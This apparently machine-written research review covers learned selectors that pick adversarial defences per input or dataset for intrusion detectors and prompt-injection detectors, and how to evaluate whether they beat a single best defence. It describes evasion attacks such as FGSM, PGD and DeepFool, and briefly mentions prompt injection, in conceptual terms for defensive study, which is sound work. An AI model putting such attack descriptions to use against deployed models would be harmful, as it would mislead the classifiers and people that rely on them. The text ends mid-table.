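# Learned selection of adversarial defences: the evidence, and whether it carries over to new models and datasets

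## What is a learned defence selector, and to what might it generalise?

Attackers can provoke machine-learning models into making mistakes, and researchers have published many defences. A learned defence selector is a model that chooses among these defences. It learns from a record of past cases (the training history), each with the measured results of several defences. For a case outside that record, it then picks a defence from a fixed set, called its portfolio. Only a handful of the studies found for this report build such a selector, most of them from 2025 and 2026. These selectors protect network intrusion detectors, classifiers of time series such as sensor readings, and language models that read untrusted text. It remains unclear how well the selectors choose when the attack, the data or the protected model differs from everything in the training history.

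### Attacks and defences

In the basic attack, someone slightly changes an input that the model classifies correctly so that the model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this an evasion attack and the altered input an adversarial example. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Attack methods differ mainly in how they find the change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that raises the model's error fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and after each one pulls the result back inside the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make in some stated measure. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign the input to another class. All three need access to the model's internals, whereas ZOO, a black-box attack, estimates the same directions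 by querying the model and using its outputs.

In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples while the model trains and pair each with its correct label. An image classifier, for example, might train on thousands of subtly altered stop signs so that it learns to label them correctly. NIST counts this among the few defences that have remained effective, though it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data and adds a lot of computation to training. Input preprocessing cleans the input without changing the model. Feature squeezing, for instance, might round each pixel from 256 brightness levels to 8, which erases most changes of two or three levels. Distillation trains a second network on the graded probabilities of a first one (90% stop sign, 7% speed limit) instead of hard labels, which smooths the boundary between classes. The Carlini–Wagner attack later defeated the original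 version, defensive distillation.

Detection means trying to spot an altered input so that the system can refuse it or handle it separately. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) explains that feature squeezing can also be used this way, by running the model on the original and the squeezed input and raising an alarm if the answers differ. Detection is also a common defence against prompt injection, where instructions hidden in an email or web page hijack a language model that reads it.

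### Why no single defence wins everywhere

The case for a selector rests on defences having different strengths. *Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from prompt injection. A small classifier built on the language model DeBERTa missed none of the attacks in the paper's "tool" category, while GPT-4o, a far larger model prompted to judge each input, missed 21%. In the "hidden" category, the classifier missed 36% of attacks and GPT-4o missed 14%. The published rates imply only 42 attacks in the tool category, so the exact margin deserves little weight, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance.

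The best defence can also change with the dataset. *SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) compared ten defences for intrusion detectors on four collections of network traffic. Adversarial training with PGD had the best average on one, a variant called TRADES on another, and adding random noise during training on the remaining two. *DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), which describes the researchers' earlier system, found that feature squeezing was the best fixed defence on the dataset where TRADES later won. The researchers went from six attacks to nine and from nine defences to ten between the two papers, so the best defence for a dataset depends partly on which attacks they run.

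*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect some of this. It studies a toy problem in which a classifier must predict a label *y* of +1 or −1. One input, *x*₀, equals *y* with a fixed probability of at least one half. Another *d* inputs each weakly indicate *y*, following a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean *yη*, where *η* = α/√*d* for some constant α. One attacker may shift every input by up to 2*η*, which is enough to reverse all the weak signals but far too little to flip *x*₀. A second attacker may make changes that add up to 2 in total, which is enough to flip *x*₀ but barely changes the sum of the weak signals. A classifier that relies on *x*₀ therefore withstands the first attacker but not the second, while one that relies on the sum does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's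 error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than random guessing.

Training against several attack types at once does less harm on real data. On two standard sets of small images, a model trained this way usually had an error rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained against each type alone, although one combination of attacks on handwritten digits led to a much larger increase.

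Sending each input to a specialist defence does not let a selector escape the trade-off in the worst case. A selector and its portfolio together are still one function from input to label, so the bound in the toy problem applies to the whole system if the attacker optimises against all of it. Selection can help when attacks leave traces that the selector can detect, or when the selector has information beyond the input, such as which dataset it is protecting. Whether either condition holds depends on the particular attacks and deployment, and has to be measured.

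The same holds for algorithms in general. In their survey *Automated Algorithm Selection*, Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) note that people often use the "no free lunch" theorem to explain why no algorithm wins everywhere, but the theorem strictly applies only if every conceivable problem may turn up. Real problems are far more structured. Different algorithms do win on different cases in practice, but no theorem guarantees this for a given set of algorithms.

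### Rice's scheme

Selecting a defence is a case of the more general problem of algorithm selection. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue University report that appeared as an article in 1976, set out how one might choose an algorithm for each problem. The survey *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (2012) describes his basic version as a space of problems, a space of algorithms and a mapping from each problem-algorithm pair to its performance. Nobody knows how the algorithms will perform on a new problem before running them, so Rice's refined version adds a space of features, which are measurable properties of the problem used to make the choice.

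In defence selection, the problems are the cases to defend, which may be single inputs, datasets or whole deployments. The algorithms are the defences in the portfolio. The features are meta-features, such as the number of columns in a dataset or the amount of high-frequency noise in a signal. A performance matrix, with one row per past case and one column per defence, holds the measured part of the performance mapping. The selector is the learned rule that maps meta-features to a defence.

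*ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for this kind of research, defines the task formally. Let *m*(*i*, *a*) be the performance of algorithm *a* on case *i*, and let cases follow a distribution *D*. The task is to find the mapping *s* from cases to algorithms that gives the best expected value of *m*(*i*, *s*(*i*)) for *i* drawn from *D*. A selector that does well by this definition does well on average over cases from *D*, but it may not do well on cases from a different distribution.

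Rice's scheme also does not specify which features to use, though *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2022), a study of bin-packing heuristics, points out that success depends on their quality. Kerschke and colleagues want features that distinguish the cases, take little computation, apply broadly and do not duplicate each other. Researchers have spent decades building sets of more than a hundred features for classical problems such as logical satisfiability. In the studies found, defence selectors have no comparable sets and often use just the raw input columns or a neural network's internal summary of the data.

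### From past cases to a choice

SAGE shows the whole pipeline. Chen and colleagues began with four public intrusion datasets of network traffic records, each labelled benign or malicious. They trained an undefended neural network and the ten defences on the training part of each dataset. They then attacked the test part with nine methods at four strengths (ε of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), producing 36 attacked copies per dataset. All ten defences processed the copies at ε = 0.1, and their macro F1 scores filled the performance matrix. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and gives every class equal weight. The best defence in each row became the label, and a standard classifier, either XGBoost or a random forest, learned to predict that label from the record. In use, the selector picks a defence for each new record, and only that defence classifies it.

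The labelling step is ambiguous. Macro F1 is calculated over a batch of records, but on a single record a defence is either right or wrong, and several defences will often be right. If the label comes from the batch, all records from one attack have the same label, and the selector only has to recognise the attack. It would then be quite likely to have trouble with unfamiliar attacks. If the label comes from the single record, some tie-break decides among the defences that were right.

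Using a selector is faster than running every defence. In SAGE, the full portfolio took 24 to 27 milliseconds per record, while the selector and its chosen defence took about one millisecond. Running every defence also leaves the problem of deciding which result to believe. With a satisfiability problem, one can run many solvers side by side and stop when any of them finds a solution, because a solution is easy to check. When ten defences disagree about a network record, there is no such check, so one must either choose which to believe, which is the selection problem again, or take a vote, which has its own weaknesses.

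### Three kinds of selector on one case

Garouani (2025), in *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection*, breaks such systems into meta-features, a meta-model and a meta-target, the thing that the meta-model learns to predict. The common selector types differ mostly in how they use the performance matrix for that target. An invented example makes the difference visible. Suppose an operator has four past cases, a single meta-feature (the share of input columns that look altered) and three defences, with accuracy under attack in per cent:

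| Past case | Share altered | Adversarial training | Feature squeezing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 66 | 65 | 52 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 72 | 70 | 55 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 82 | 75 | 59 |

A new case has a share of 0.3. A classifier learns only which defence won in each row, which was squeezing once and adversarial training three times. The simplest rule that fits puts the border halfway between the first two cases, at 0.25, so the classifier picks adversarial training for the new case. DYNAMITE and SAGE are classifiers of this type.

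A nearest-neighbour selector finds the most similar past case and chooses the defence that worked best there. Here that is case 2, so it again chooses adversarial training. With two neighbours, it would average the scores from cases 1 and 2, which gives 67.5 for squeezing and 53 for adversarial training, and choose squeezing instead. ReLATE+ uses the nearest past dataset, and SAGE includes a nearest-neighbour selector as a baseline.

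The last type of selector predicts how well every defence will perform and chooses the one with the highest prediction. A straight line fitted to each column gives, at 0.3, about 55 for adversarial training, 69 for squeezing and 52 for distillation, so the selector chooses squeezing. *Run2Survive* (2020), from the general literature, calls such predictors surrogate models because they replace measurements that would take too much computation. SCOUT, the system of Zhang and colleagues, is of this type. It uses a small language model to predict whether each detector will be correct on the input and how long it will take.

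The disagreement arises because the labels record which defence won but not by how much. Adversarial training beats squeezing by one point in case 2 and loses by thirty in case 1, but the classifier weights both cases equally. Squeezing has the better average over the table, 70 against 65, although it wins only one of the four cases. Some classifiers correct for this by weighting each mistake by the number of points it loses. How much any selector gains over always using the defence with the best average has to be measured separately.

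### One choice per deployment, or one per input

A selector can choose once for a whole dataset or separately for each input. ReLATE+ chooses once per dataset. It finds the past dataset most similar to the new one, takes the three models that did best on it, trains them on the new data and keeps the best. It chooses among 14 neural-network designs for time series, which are defences only in a loose sense, since the protection comes from picking a design that resists attack. Choosing once per dataset can take hours and can include a trial on the new data. SAGE and SCOUT choose for each input, so the choice has to be fast and there is no trial.

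The scale at which a selector chooses also changes what counts as a training example. For a selector that chooses per dataset, each example is a whole dataset, and a few dozen examples would already be a large training history. A per-input selector can learn from hundreds of thousands of records, but those records may all come from one network under nine attacks. In that case, they amount to only one example for learning whether its choices carry over to another network.

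A meta-learned defence differs from both kinds because it adapts but does not choose among defences. It is a single defence whose training procedure or starting weights developers learned over many tasks.

### Six kinds of novelty

"Works on unseen cases" can mean at least six things:

1. New inputs: fresh records from a dataset in the training history, under attacks and at strengths that the history also contains.
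2. New attack strength: the same attack method with a different ε. SAGE's selector learned from attacks at ε = 0.1 and faced 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3.
3. New attack type: a method missing from the history. Chen and colleagues retrained SAGE without an attack designed for tabular data (CaFA), then also without a self-tuning version of PGD, then also without DeepFool.
4. New dataset: other data, perhaps with other columns and classes. Kocal and colleagues treated each of their datasets in turn as the newcomer.
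5. New architecture: the operator replaces the protected model with one of a different design.
6. New defence: the portfolio gains a member that the selector's training never covered.

These changes affect different parts of Rice's scheme, so passing a test on one is little evidence of passing the others. New inputs come from the same distribution *D*, so ordinary statistics apply. A new dataset may leave the selector without usable features. For example, the UNSW-NB15 traffic records have 43 columns and the X-IIoTID records have 68, so a selector trained directly on the first cannot take the second as input. If the meta-features describe only the input, a new architecture can change the true performance of each defence without changing anything the selector receives. A plain classifier can never choose a new defence, because that defence is not among its training labels. SCOUT gets round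 this by running the new defence on 400 reference inputs and giving the results to the predictor.

Evidence on single defences already shows that generalising to a new attack strength is different from generalising to a new attack type. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that robustness to one type of perturbation need not carry over to another and sometimes reduces robustness to it, and that a wide range of perturbation sizes must be tested to tell whether it carries over. SAGE shows a similar difference in a selector. On one industrial dataset, its score against DeepFool was 36% when the training history included DeepFool at a single strength, and 1% when the history left DeepFool out.

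## How can one tell whether a selector beats always using one good defence?

A selector's accuracy under attack, say 55%, can only be judged against what the defences in its portfolio would have scored on the same cases. The selector should at least beat the single best defence, the one with the best average over the training history, because an operator could use that defence everywhere without a selector. The upper limit is the oracle, which picks the best defence for each case in hindsight.

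### Three defences in four deployments

Suppose an operator has three defences, A, B and C, and four deployments to protect. The figures in this invented example are robust accuracy, the percentage of attacked inputs that the protected model still classifies correctly.

| | Deployment 1 | Deployment 2 | Deployment 3 | Deployment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 60 | 55 | 50 | 20 | 46.25 |
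| Defence B | 50 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 48.75 |
| Defence C | 30 | 35 | 62 | 50 | 44.25 |
| Selector choosing A, B, A, C | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Oracle | 60 | 60 | 62 | 50 | 58 |

B has the best average, although it is the best choice in only one deployment. Assume that it also came first in the training history, which makes it the single best defence.

Regret is the number of points that a choice loses to the oracle. The selector loses 12 points in deployment 3, where it picked A instead of C, and nothing elsewhere, so its average regret is 3. Always using B has an average regret of 9.25. The share of the gap closed puts the two together:

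(selector − single best defence) / (oracle − single best defence) = (55 − 48.75) / (58 − 48.75) = 6.25 / 9.25 ≈ 68%

A selector that learned to always choose A would score 46.25 and close −2.5 / 9.25, or about −27%, of the gap. A negative share means the operator would have done better without the selector.

Publications calculate these quantities differently. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, report the share of the gap that remains, so their 0.38 means that 62% of the gap was closed. They choose the single best algorithm using the training cases, as an operator would have to. *ASlib* chooses it using all the cases, including the test cases, which makes the baseline slightly harder to beat. Both count the time spent on selection. Lindauer and colleagues note that on some industrial logic problems, computing the features can take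 more than half of the time allowed for solving the problem.

### Comparisons that flatter a selector

"Better than random" is a weak claim, because weak defences in a portfolio lower the random score and a selector can beat it just by learning to avoid them. Picking among A, B and C at random would score 46.4 on average. A selector that used B everywhere except in deployment 2, where it chose A, would score 47.5, which is better than random choice but worse than always using B.

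This happens in practice in language-model routing, where a selector called a router decides which language model should answer each query. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compares routers on 21 datasets and 33 models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists average scores from this benchmark of 48.79 for random choice, 61.33 for a router called RouterDC and 68.01 for the best single model. RouterDC beat random choice by more than 12 points but scored almost 7 points lower than sending every query to the best single model.

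Averages of relative improvement can mislead even more. Compared with always using A, the selector in the table gains nothing in deployments 1 and 3, 9% in deployment 2 and 150% in deployment 4, where accuracy rises from 20 to 50. The mean improvement is 40%, though average accuracy is only 19% higher. If A had scored 2 instead of 20 in deployment 4, the mean improvement would be about 600%, nearly all of it from that deployment. Differences in percentage points avoid this problem. The share of the gap closed has a similar weakness when the oracle barely beats the single best defence. If the oracle scores half a point above that defence and the selector half a point below it, the share is −100%. It is therefore best to give the scores as well.

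A selector can also predict performance accurately and still choose badly. Petelin (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, trained a model to predict how close each of five optimisation algorithms would get to a function's minimum, using only the range of the function's sampled values. The model's squared error was about a tenth of that of a baseline that always predicted the average, but its predictions ranked the algorithms no better than a constant ranking did. The model had learned that functions with large values produce large errors, which is true of all five algorithms. Similarly, a defence selector may learn that a dataset is hard for every defence without learning which defence to use there.

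Some selectors pick several candidates (three in ReLATE+), test them on the new case and keep the best. Testing helps a great deal even if the candidates are arbitrary. In the example, an operator who picks two of the three defences at random, tests both in the deployment and keeps the better one can expect an average of 55.3 if the tests are accurate, slightly more than the selector scored without testing. So a selector that may test *k* candidates has to be compared with the best of *k* random candidates, tested in the same way.

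A well-chosen fixed list of defences is harder to beat than a single defence. Trying A and C everywhere would score 56.75, even though neither is the single best defence. *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020), which describes a system that searches for neural networks for tabular data, builds such a list from a performance matrix. The method starts with the entry that has the lowest average regret, then repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the list's regret. In the example, it would pick B and then C, which together would score 55.5.

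The oracle can also mislead. It takes the highest measured score in each case, and the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), a study of routing, corrects for this bias, known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten defences all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The oracle would appear to score about 53%, but no selector could have a true accuracy above 50%. Lindauer and colleagues suspect a similar bias in a set of random satisfiability problems from the 2015 competition, where the data came from single runs of heavily randomised solvers. The oracle looked 12 times as good as the single best solver, yet most entries did no better than that solver.

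The oracle's score also depends on whether it chooses once per dataset or once per input. In the routing averages, the per-dataset oracle scores 73.10 and the per-query oracle scores 91.64. The best router scored 71.94, which closes 77% of the gap to the per-dataset oracle and 17% of the gap to the per-query oracle. The per-query oracle gets credit whenever any of the 33 models is right, even by a lucky guess, so much of the gap to it may be impossible for any router to close.

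### Holding out whole groups

The measures above apply to any set of test cases, but checking whether a selector's choices carry over to a new dataset requires a held-out-group test. The researcher removes every row of one dataset from the training history, uses the remaining rows both to train the selector and to find the single best defence, and then lets the selector choose for the removed dataset. The researcher repeats this for each dataset. To test whether the choices carry over to a new architecture or attack type, the researcher holds out one architecture or attack type at a time instead.

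Petelin shows how much a selector's measured advantage can depend on whether the test functions also appear in training. The experiment trained models to rank five optimisation algorithms on 24 mathematical functions, each with 15 variants that were mostly shifted copies. The error is the share of algorithm pairs ranked in the wrong order. When variants of every function were in both training and test, always predicting the average ranking had an error of about 0.30, and a model with standard features had 0.10. A model with deliberately uninformative features, such as the average sine of the sampled values, had 0.13. The best model, at 0.05, used only the number of the function. When Petelin held out whole functions, all of these models did about as well as the average ranking. Their earlier advantage had come from identifying the function and reusing what they had learned in training about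 which algorithms did well on it.

A selector that recognises its datasets would look equally good on new records from those datasets but would have no basis for choosing a defence on another dataset. Relying on cues that predict the answer only in the training data is called *shortcut learning*. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) devised a test for it in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They trained a model to predict how often one optimiser beats another, using two optimisers that consider only the order of the values they sample. Then they stretched and squeezed the values of the test problems without changing their order. Both optimisers behaved as before, so the correct predictions stayed the same, but the model's R² (1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always predicting the average) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot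 alter stayed at 0.45.

The direct evidence covers one pair of optimisers on one benchmark, though four more random stretchings gave even lower values, between −0.04 and 0.13. When Tanaka and colleagues held out whole functions, the median R² was at most −0.16 in every variant they tried, which is worse than predicting the average. A defence selector could be tested similarly by changing something that affects none of the defences, such as the units of a column that they all rescale, and checking whether the selector's choices change.

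Held-out-group tests also make clear how little data there usually is. Suppose the selector's gain over the single best defence varies between datasets with standard deviation τ and between records within a dataset with standard deviation σ. With *G* datasets of *n* records each, the variance of the average gain is

τ²/*G* + σ²/(*Gn*)

Adding records shrinks only the second term. If τ is 10 points and there are four datasets, the standard error cannot fall below 5 points, however many records each dataset has. The sample size for transfer is therefore the number of datasets or architectures, not the number of records. Even beating the single best defence on all four datasets is weak evidence for a selector, because a selector that was only equally good would do so by chance one time in sixteen.

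Adding groups takes a lot of computation, because each one requires running the whole portfolio again. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) reports that several of the performance matrices in the ASlib library took more than 100 days of processor time to fill, and some took as much as three years.

### Leaks to check for

Information from the test cases can leak into training even when the test set is held out. The simplest leak occurs when the same record appears in both the training and test data. A performance matrix for single inputs may contain each record dozens of times, once for every combination of attack and strength. If the selector trains on the FGSM copy of a record and is tested on the PGD copy, it can recognise the record, so all copies must go on the same side of the split. The matrix should also exclude records used to train the defences, because a defence usually does better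 on data it trained on, and the selector would learn from inflated scores.

Near-duplicate attacks are harder to spot because their names differ. FGSM is essentially PGD with a single step, and several other published attacks are refinements of PGD. Removing PGD from the training history but keeping a self-tuning version of it is a poor test of a new attack type, so it is safer to hold out the whole family.

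Any decision that someone makes after looking at test scores counts as tuning on test data. This includes choosing the selector's settings, its meta-features, the defences in its portfolio and which of several trained selectors to report. *ASlib* uses nested cross-validation to avoid tuning the settings on test data. It splits the cases into ten parts, tests on each part in turn and tunes the settings by cross-validation within the other nine.

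Luck can make a selector look better than it is, just as tuning on the test data can. The winner of the 2017 competition, ASAP.v2, did extremely well on one set of constraint problems. When Lindauer and colleagues reran it on that set with 1,500 random seeds, fewer than 1 in 200 runs scored as well. With its median score on that set, it would have finished third overall.

### What algorithm selection achieved outside security

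Algorithm selection has a good record when tested on new cases of a familiar kind. *ASlib* tried seven standard models on 17 performance matrices, nearly all for logic and constraint solvers. Random forests that predict each algorithm's performance closed 65% of the gap on average and were the best model on 13 of the 17. Forests that learned only which algorithm did best closed 52%, which fits the earlier point that such labels leave out how much better it did. A clustering method closed 22%. Three of the seven models did worse than the single best solver on one set of industrial satisfiability problems. These averages are probably somewhat inflated, since most of the data came from publications that advocate algorithm selection.

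Competitions give a stricter test because the entrants cannot see the test results. All eight entries in 2015 closed between 52% and 63% of the gap. The organisers of the 2017 Open Algorithm Selection Challenge gathered 11 sets of problems, eight of them new to the entrants. They released full results for the training cases but only the features of the test cases. ASAP.v2 won, closing 62% of the gap. Two of the eight entries, AS-RF and AS-ASL, did much worse than the single best solver, closing an average of −110% and −151% of the gap. Another entry, \*Zilla, closed 7%, and a corrected version run outside the competition closed 43%. Specialists built all of these systems and trained them on cases from the same problem sets used for testing.

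The 2017 set closest to choosing a defence for a new dataset was one of the hardest. The task was to choose one of 30 machine-learning algorithms for a dataset, given 105 datasets and 103 meta-features. Six of the eight entries closed at most 5% of the gap, and the best closed 22%. There was little to gain, because the oracle was only 1.02 times as good as the single best algorithm. The organisers then tested a simple random forest on 100 random splits of the datasets. It lost to the single best algorithm in 18% of the splits and closed at most 10% of the gap in half of them.

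Newer results from language-model routing are no more encouraging, even with far more data. *LLMRouterBench* covers over 400,000 queries and finds that several recent routers, including widely used commercial ones, do not reliably beat a simple baseline. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that many reach about the same accuracy, far below the oracle's. More training data, larger text encoders and further training of those encoders added only 1.24 percentage points on average. The paper's explanation is that routers learn which models are good in general but cannot predict which will succeed on a particular hard query before any model has tried it. A selector that chooses a defence from the input alone has the same limitation.

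AutoML, software that searches automatically for a good model and its settings, uses past datasets more modestly. In a meta-learned warm start, the search begins with settings that worked well on similar datasets, so a bad suggestion slows the search but does not determine the result. *Dataset2Vec* (2019) held out each of 120 datasets in turn and found that warm-started searches beat those that started at random.

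Random starts are a weak baseline, though. *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020) made a more useful comparison on 39 datasets, between a warm start from the nearest past datasets and a fixed list of settings used for every dataset, without meta-features. The fixed list beat a search without a warm start in every case, and beat the nearest-dataset method in all but one. Past results clearly helped, but there is no sign here that matching the new dataset to similar old ones added anything.

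The largest study of this kind leaves the same question open. Garouani ran eight classification algorithms with at least 1,000 settings each on 400 datasets, which gave more than four million results, and described each dataset by 41 meta-features. A nearest-neighbour selector then recommended algorithms and settings for 30 datasets outside that collection. Compared with the AutoML systems TPOT and Auto-sklearn, it did best on 19 of the 30 and worst on 2. This is good evidence that stored results can replace a long search. But the survey's comparison does not include the one configuration with the best average over the 400 datasets, so it cannot show whether choosing a configuration for each dataset helped.

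*Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues, 2026) did include such a baseline when testing transfer between collections of problems. The study tested eight optimisation algorithms on two academic collections of mathematical functions, one set of robot-movement problems and one set of drone path-planning problems. A random forest trained on one collection chose algorithms for the others, while the baseline always used the algorithm with the best average in the training collection. Scores ran from 0 for always choosing the worst algorithm to 1 for always choosing the best.

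On the smallest problems, with six variables, transfer mostly failed. The exception was a selector trained on one academic collection and tested on drone problems, which beat the baseline, the algorithm that was best on average in training, by as much as 0.8. A gain that large is possible only where the baseline scores 0.2 or less, so the baseline must have been a very poor choice for some drone problems. On larger problems, selectors transferred between a few pairs of collections but not between others. Selectors trained on a collection with one dominant algorithm typically just learned to favour that algorithm.

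When Cenikj and colleagues merged all four collections, every selector beat the baseline, and they recommend training on such mixtures. However, the training and test sets both contained problems from every collection, so the experiment measured performance on familiar collections. They did not test whether a selector trained on all four would choose well for a fifth.

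## What have selectors achieved that choose a defence for each input to an intrusion detector?

SAGE, the most broadly tested selector for intrusion detectors, had a higher average macro F1 than the single best defence on each of its four datasets, by 2 to 9 points. It closed 8% to 51% of the gap between that defence and the oracle. The 201% improvement reported in the paper's abstract comes from one dataset and almost entirely from one attack. The gains of 2 to 9 points may also shrink on new traffic, because the researchers seem to have tested the selector on altered copies of the same records it was trained on. AMDS, a related system that reweights its classifiers instead of choosing a defence, gained about 4 points of accuracy on one dataset and nothing on another.

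### A forerunner that chose among ordinary classifiers

*Apollon* (Paya, Arroni and colleagues, 2024) switches between classifiers from one input to the next, mainly to stop attackers from learning how the detector behaves. It groups network traffic into clusters, trains a copy of every classifier on each cluster, and counts each classifier's successes *S* and failures *F*. When a record arrives, Apollon draws a random number for each classifier from a Beta(*S* + 1, *F* + 1) distribution and uses the classifier with the highest number. This method, Thompson sampling, mostly picks classifiers that have done well but keeps trying those with few results. For example, a classifier with 8 successes and 2 failures would still handle slightly more than one record in ten when competing with one that has 90 successes and 10 failures, because ten results leave its true success rate uncertain.

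Apollon needs no attacked records for training, so it starts with no information about which classifier withstands which attack. It can learn this in use only if it gets feedback on whether its answers were right. DYNAMITE and SAGE learn from simulated attacks instead.

### DYNAMITE

Chen and colleagues built DYNAMITE with the pipeline already described for SAGE, using XGBoost as the selector. It covers six attacks, nine defences and two datasets. As in SAGE, the selector trained on attacks at ε = 0.1 and then faced the same attacks at the other three strengths. (The paper counts 8 training sets and 16 test sets, though six attacks at four strengths make 6 and 18.)

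On UNSW-NB15, DYNAMITE had an average macro F1 of 77.5%, compared with 69.6% for the single best defence, 61.6% for random choice and 79.2% for the oracle. It closed 82% of the gap between the single best defence and the oracle. On WUSTL-IIoT, which contains traffic from an industrial test network, DYNAMITE scored 66.7%, compared with 58.5% for the single best defence, 49.9% for random choice and 75.2% for the oracle, and closed 49% of the gap.

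The paper's introduction combines the more flattering figure from each dataset. The average improvement of 65.8% over the single best defence is the mean of six relative gains on WUSTL-IIoT. The median gain was 8.5%, but the gain against DeepFool was 352%, as the score rose from 5.6% to 25.4%. The 1.7% gap to the oracle comes from UNSW-NB15, and the gap on WUSTL-IIoT was 8.5 points. Over the other five attacks on WUSTL-IIoT, DYNAMITE still beat the single best defence by 5.9 points.

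DYNAMITE's shares of 82% and 49% are not comparable with SAGE's, because DYNAMITE's oracle is easier to get close to. It picks one defence for each attacked copy of the dataset, whereas SAGE's oracle picks one for each record.

### How SAGE picks its training records

SAGE adds three attacks, a tenth defence and two more datasets. Two of the attacks, SINI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM, refine FGSM, and the third is CaFA, the attack for tabular data. The main change to the method is active learning, in which the learner picks the examples worth labelling. Labelling takes a lot of computation because finding the best defence for a record means running all ten.

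Chen and colleagues start with a random 10% of the attacked records, sampled so that each best-defence label appears in proportion. They train a random forest on these records and use it to score the rest. To avoid near-duplicates, they add high-scoring records to the training set one at a time, each time choosing the candidate farthest from those already chosen. They repeat this process for several rounds, then train a second model, either a random forest or XGBoost, on the chosen records to serve as the selector.

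The score of a record *x* is

*S*(*x*) = *S*c(*x*) − *S*d(*x*)

*S*c measures how unsure the first forest is. For each defence, the forest estimates the probability that it is the best one for this record. The entropy of that estimate is 1 at a probability of 50% and only 0.08 at 99%, and *S*c is the average over the ten defences. *S*d depends on where the record lies among *K* clusters of records. The record gets a share *q*ᵢ in each cluster, which falls exponentially with its distance from the cluster's centre, and

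*S*d(*x*) = −(1/log *K*) Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

This value is near 0 when the record is much closer to one centre than to the others, and 1 when the record is equally far from all of them.

The formula comes from image recognition. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2023) used it in *Entropic Open-set Active Learning* to avoid paying people to label irrelevant images, such as cars in a collection meant for an animal classifier. Their clusters consist of images that annotators have already rejected. A relevant image usually has a low *S*c, because the classifier recognises it, and a high *S*d, because it resembles no particular group of rejects. They therefore choose the images with the lowest scores for labelling.

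SAGE uses the same formula but selects the records with the highest scores, and it builds its clusters from unlabelled records instead of rejected ones. The reversal makes sense for *S*c, since a selector learns more from records that the forest finds hard. But it also favours records with a low *S*d, which lie close to one cluster. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that SAGE focuses on sparsely covered regions, where unseen attacks might lie, because they interpret a high *S*d as a sign of such regions. If two records both have an *S*c of 0.9, SAGE would label one in the middle of a cluster with an *S*d of 0.2, which scores 0.7, before one far from every cluster with an *S*d of 0.9, which scores 0.

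The method may still be useful for choosing a small training set. In the paper's comparison, it matched or beat simpler active-learning methods on most datasets, and a selector trained on 1% of the records scored up to 3.4 points higher than one trained on all of them. However, the forest that chooses this 1% needs labels for 10% of the records. The experiment didn't save even the remaining labelling, because the researchers had already run every defence on every training record.

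### SAGE's results on four datasets

The next table gives macro F1 in per cent, averaged over the nine attacks at the three strengths not used in training. The researchers chose the single best defence using only the attacks at ε = 0.1, as an operator would have to. The nearest-neighbour selector computes the distance between two records as the sum of the differences between their columns. The last column is calculated from the others.

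| Dataset | Oracle | SAGE | Nearest neighbour | Single best defence | Random choice | Gap closed by SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 93.40 | 85.03 | 82.08 | 76.23 | 64.20 | 51% |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 83.33 | 61.43 | 60.72 | 59.49 | 43.25 | 8% |
| X-IIoTID | 95.85 | 84.85 | 83.94 | 80.25 | 59.81 | 30% |
| Edge-IIoT | 86.45 | 82.61 | 82.08 | 79.65 | 69.17 | 44% |

SAGE beat the single best defence against all nine attacks on UNSW-NB15 and X-IIoTID, and against seven of them on Edge-IIoT. But more than half of the average gain on Edge-IIoT came from one attack, CaFA, where the score rose from 55% to 71%.

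On unattacked traffic, SAGE also beat the single best defence by 3 to 6 points on every dataset, and it beat the undefended network on three of the four. Most traffic in a real network is not adversarial, so a fixed defence that lowers accuracy on clean data lowers it for most of the traffic the detector classifies.

The nearest-neighbour selector achieved between 63% and 82% of SAGE's gain over the single best defence. SAGE beat it by 3 points on UNSW-NB15 and by less than 1 point on the other datasets. So most of the benefit came from choosing a defence for each record, rather than from active learning or the more elaborate model.

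Chen and colleagues do not include DYNAMITE in the comparison. On the six attacks that both papers cover, SAGE, the newer system, averages higher than DYNAMITE on UNSW-NB15 (83.4% against 77.5%) but lower on WUSTL-IIoT (64.7% against 66.7%). These figures do not isolate the effect of active learning, because the portfolios and training attacks also differ.

### Where the 201% comes from

The headline improvement of 201% is the mean of nine relative gains on WUSTL-IIoT. The single best defence there was TRADES.

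| Attack | TRADES | SAGE | Difference in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 67.17 | 60.85 | −6.32 | −9% |
| PGD | 67.17 | 60.85 | −6.32 | −9% |
| FGSM | 68.68 | 62.57 | −6.11 | −9% |
| SINI-FGSM | 67.63 | 61.49 | −6.14 | −9% |
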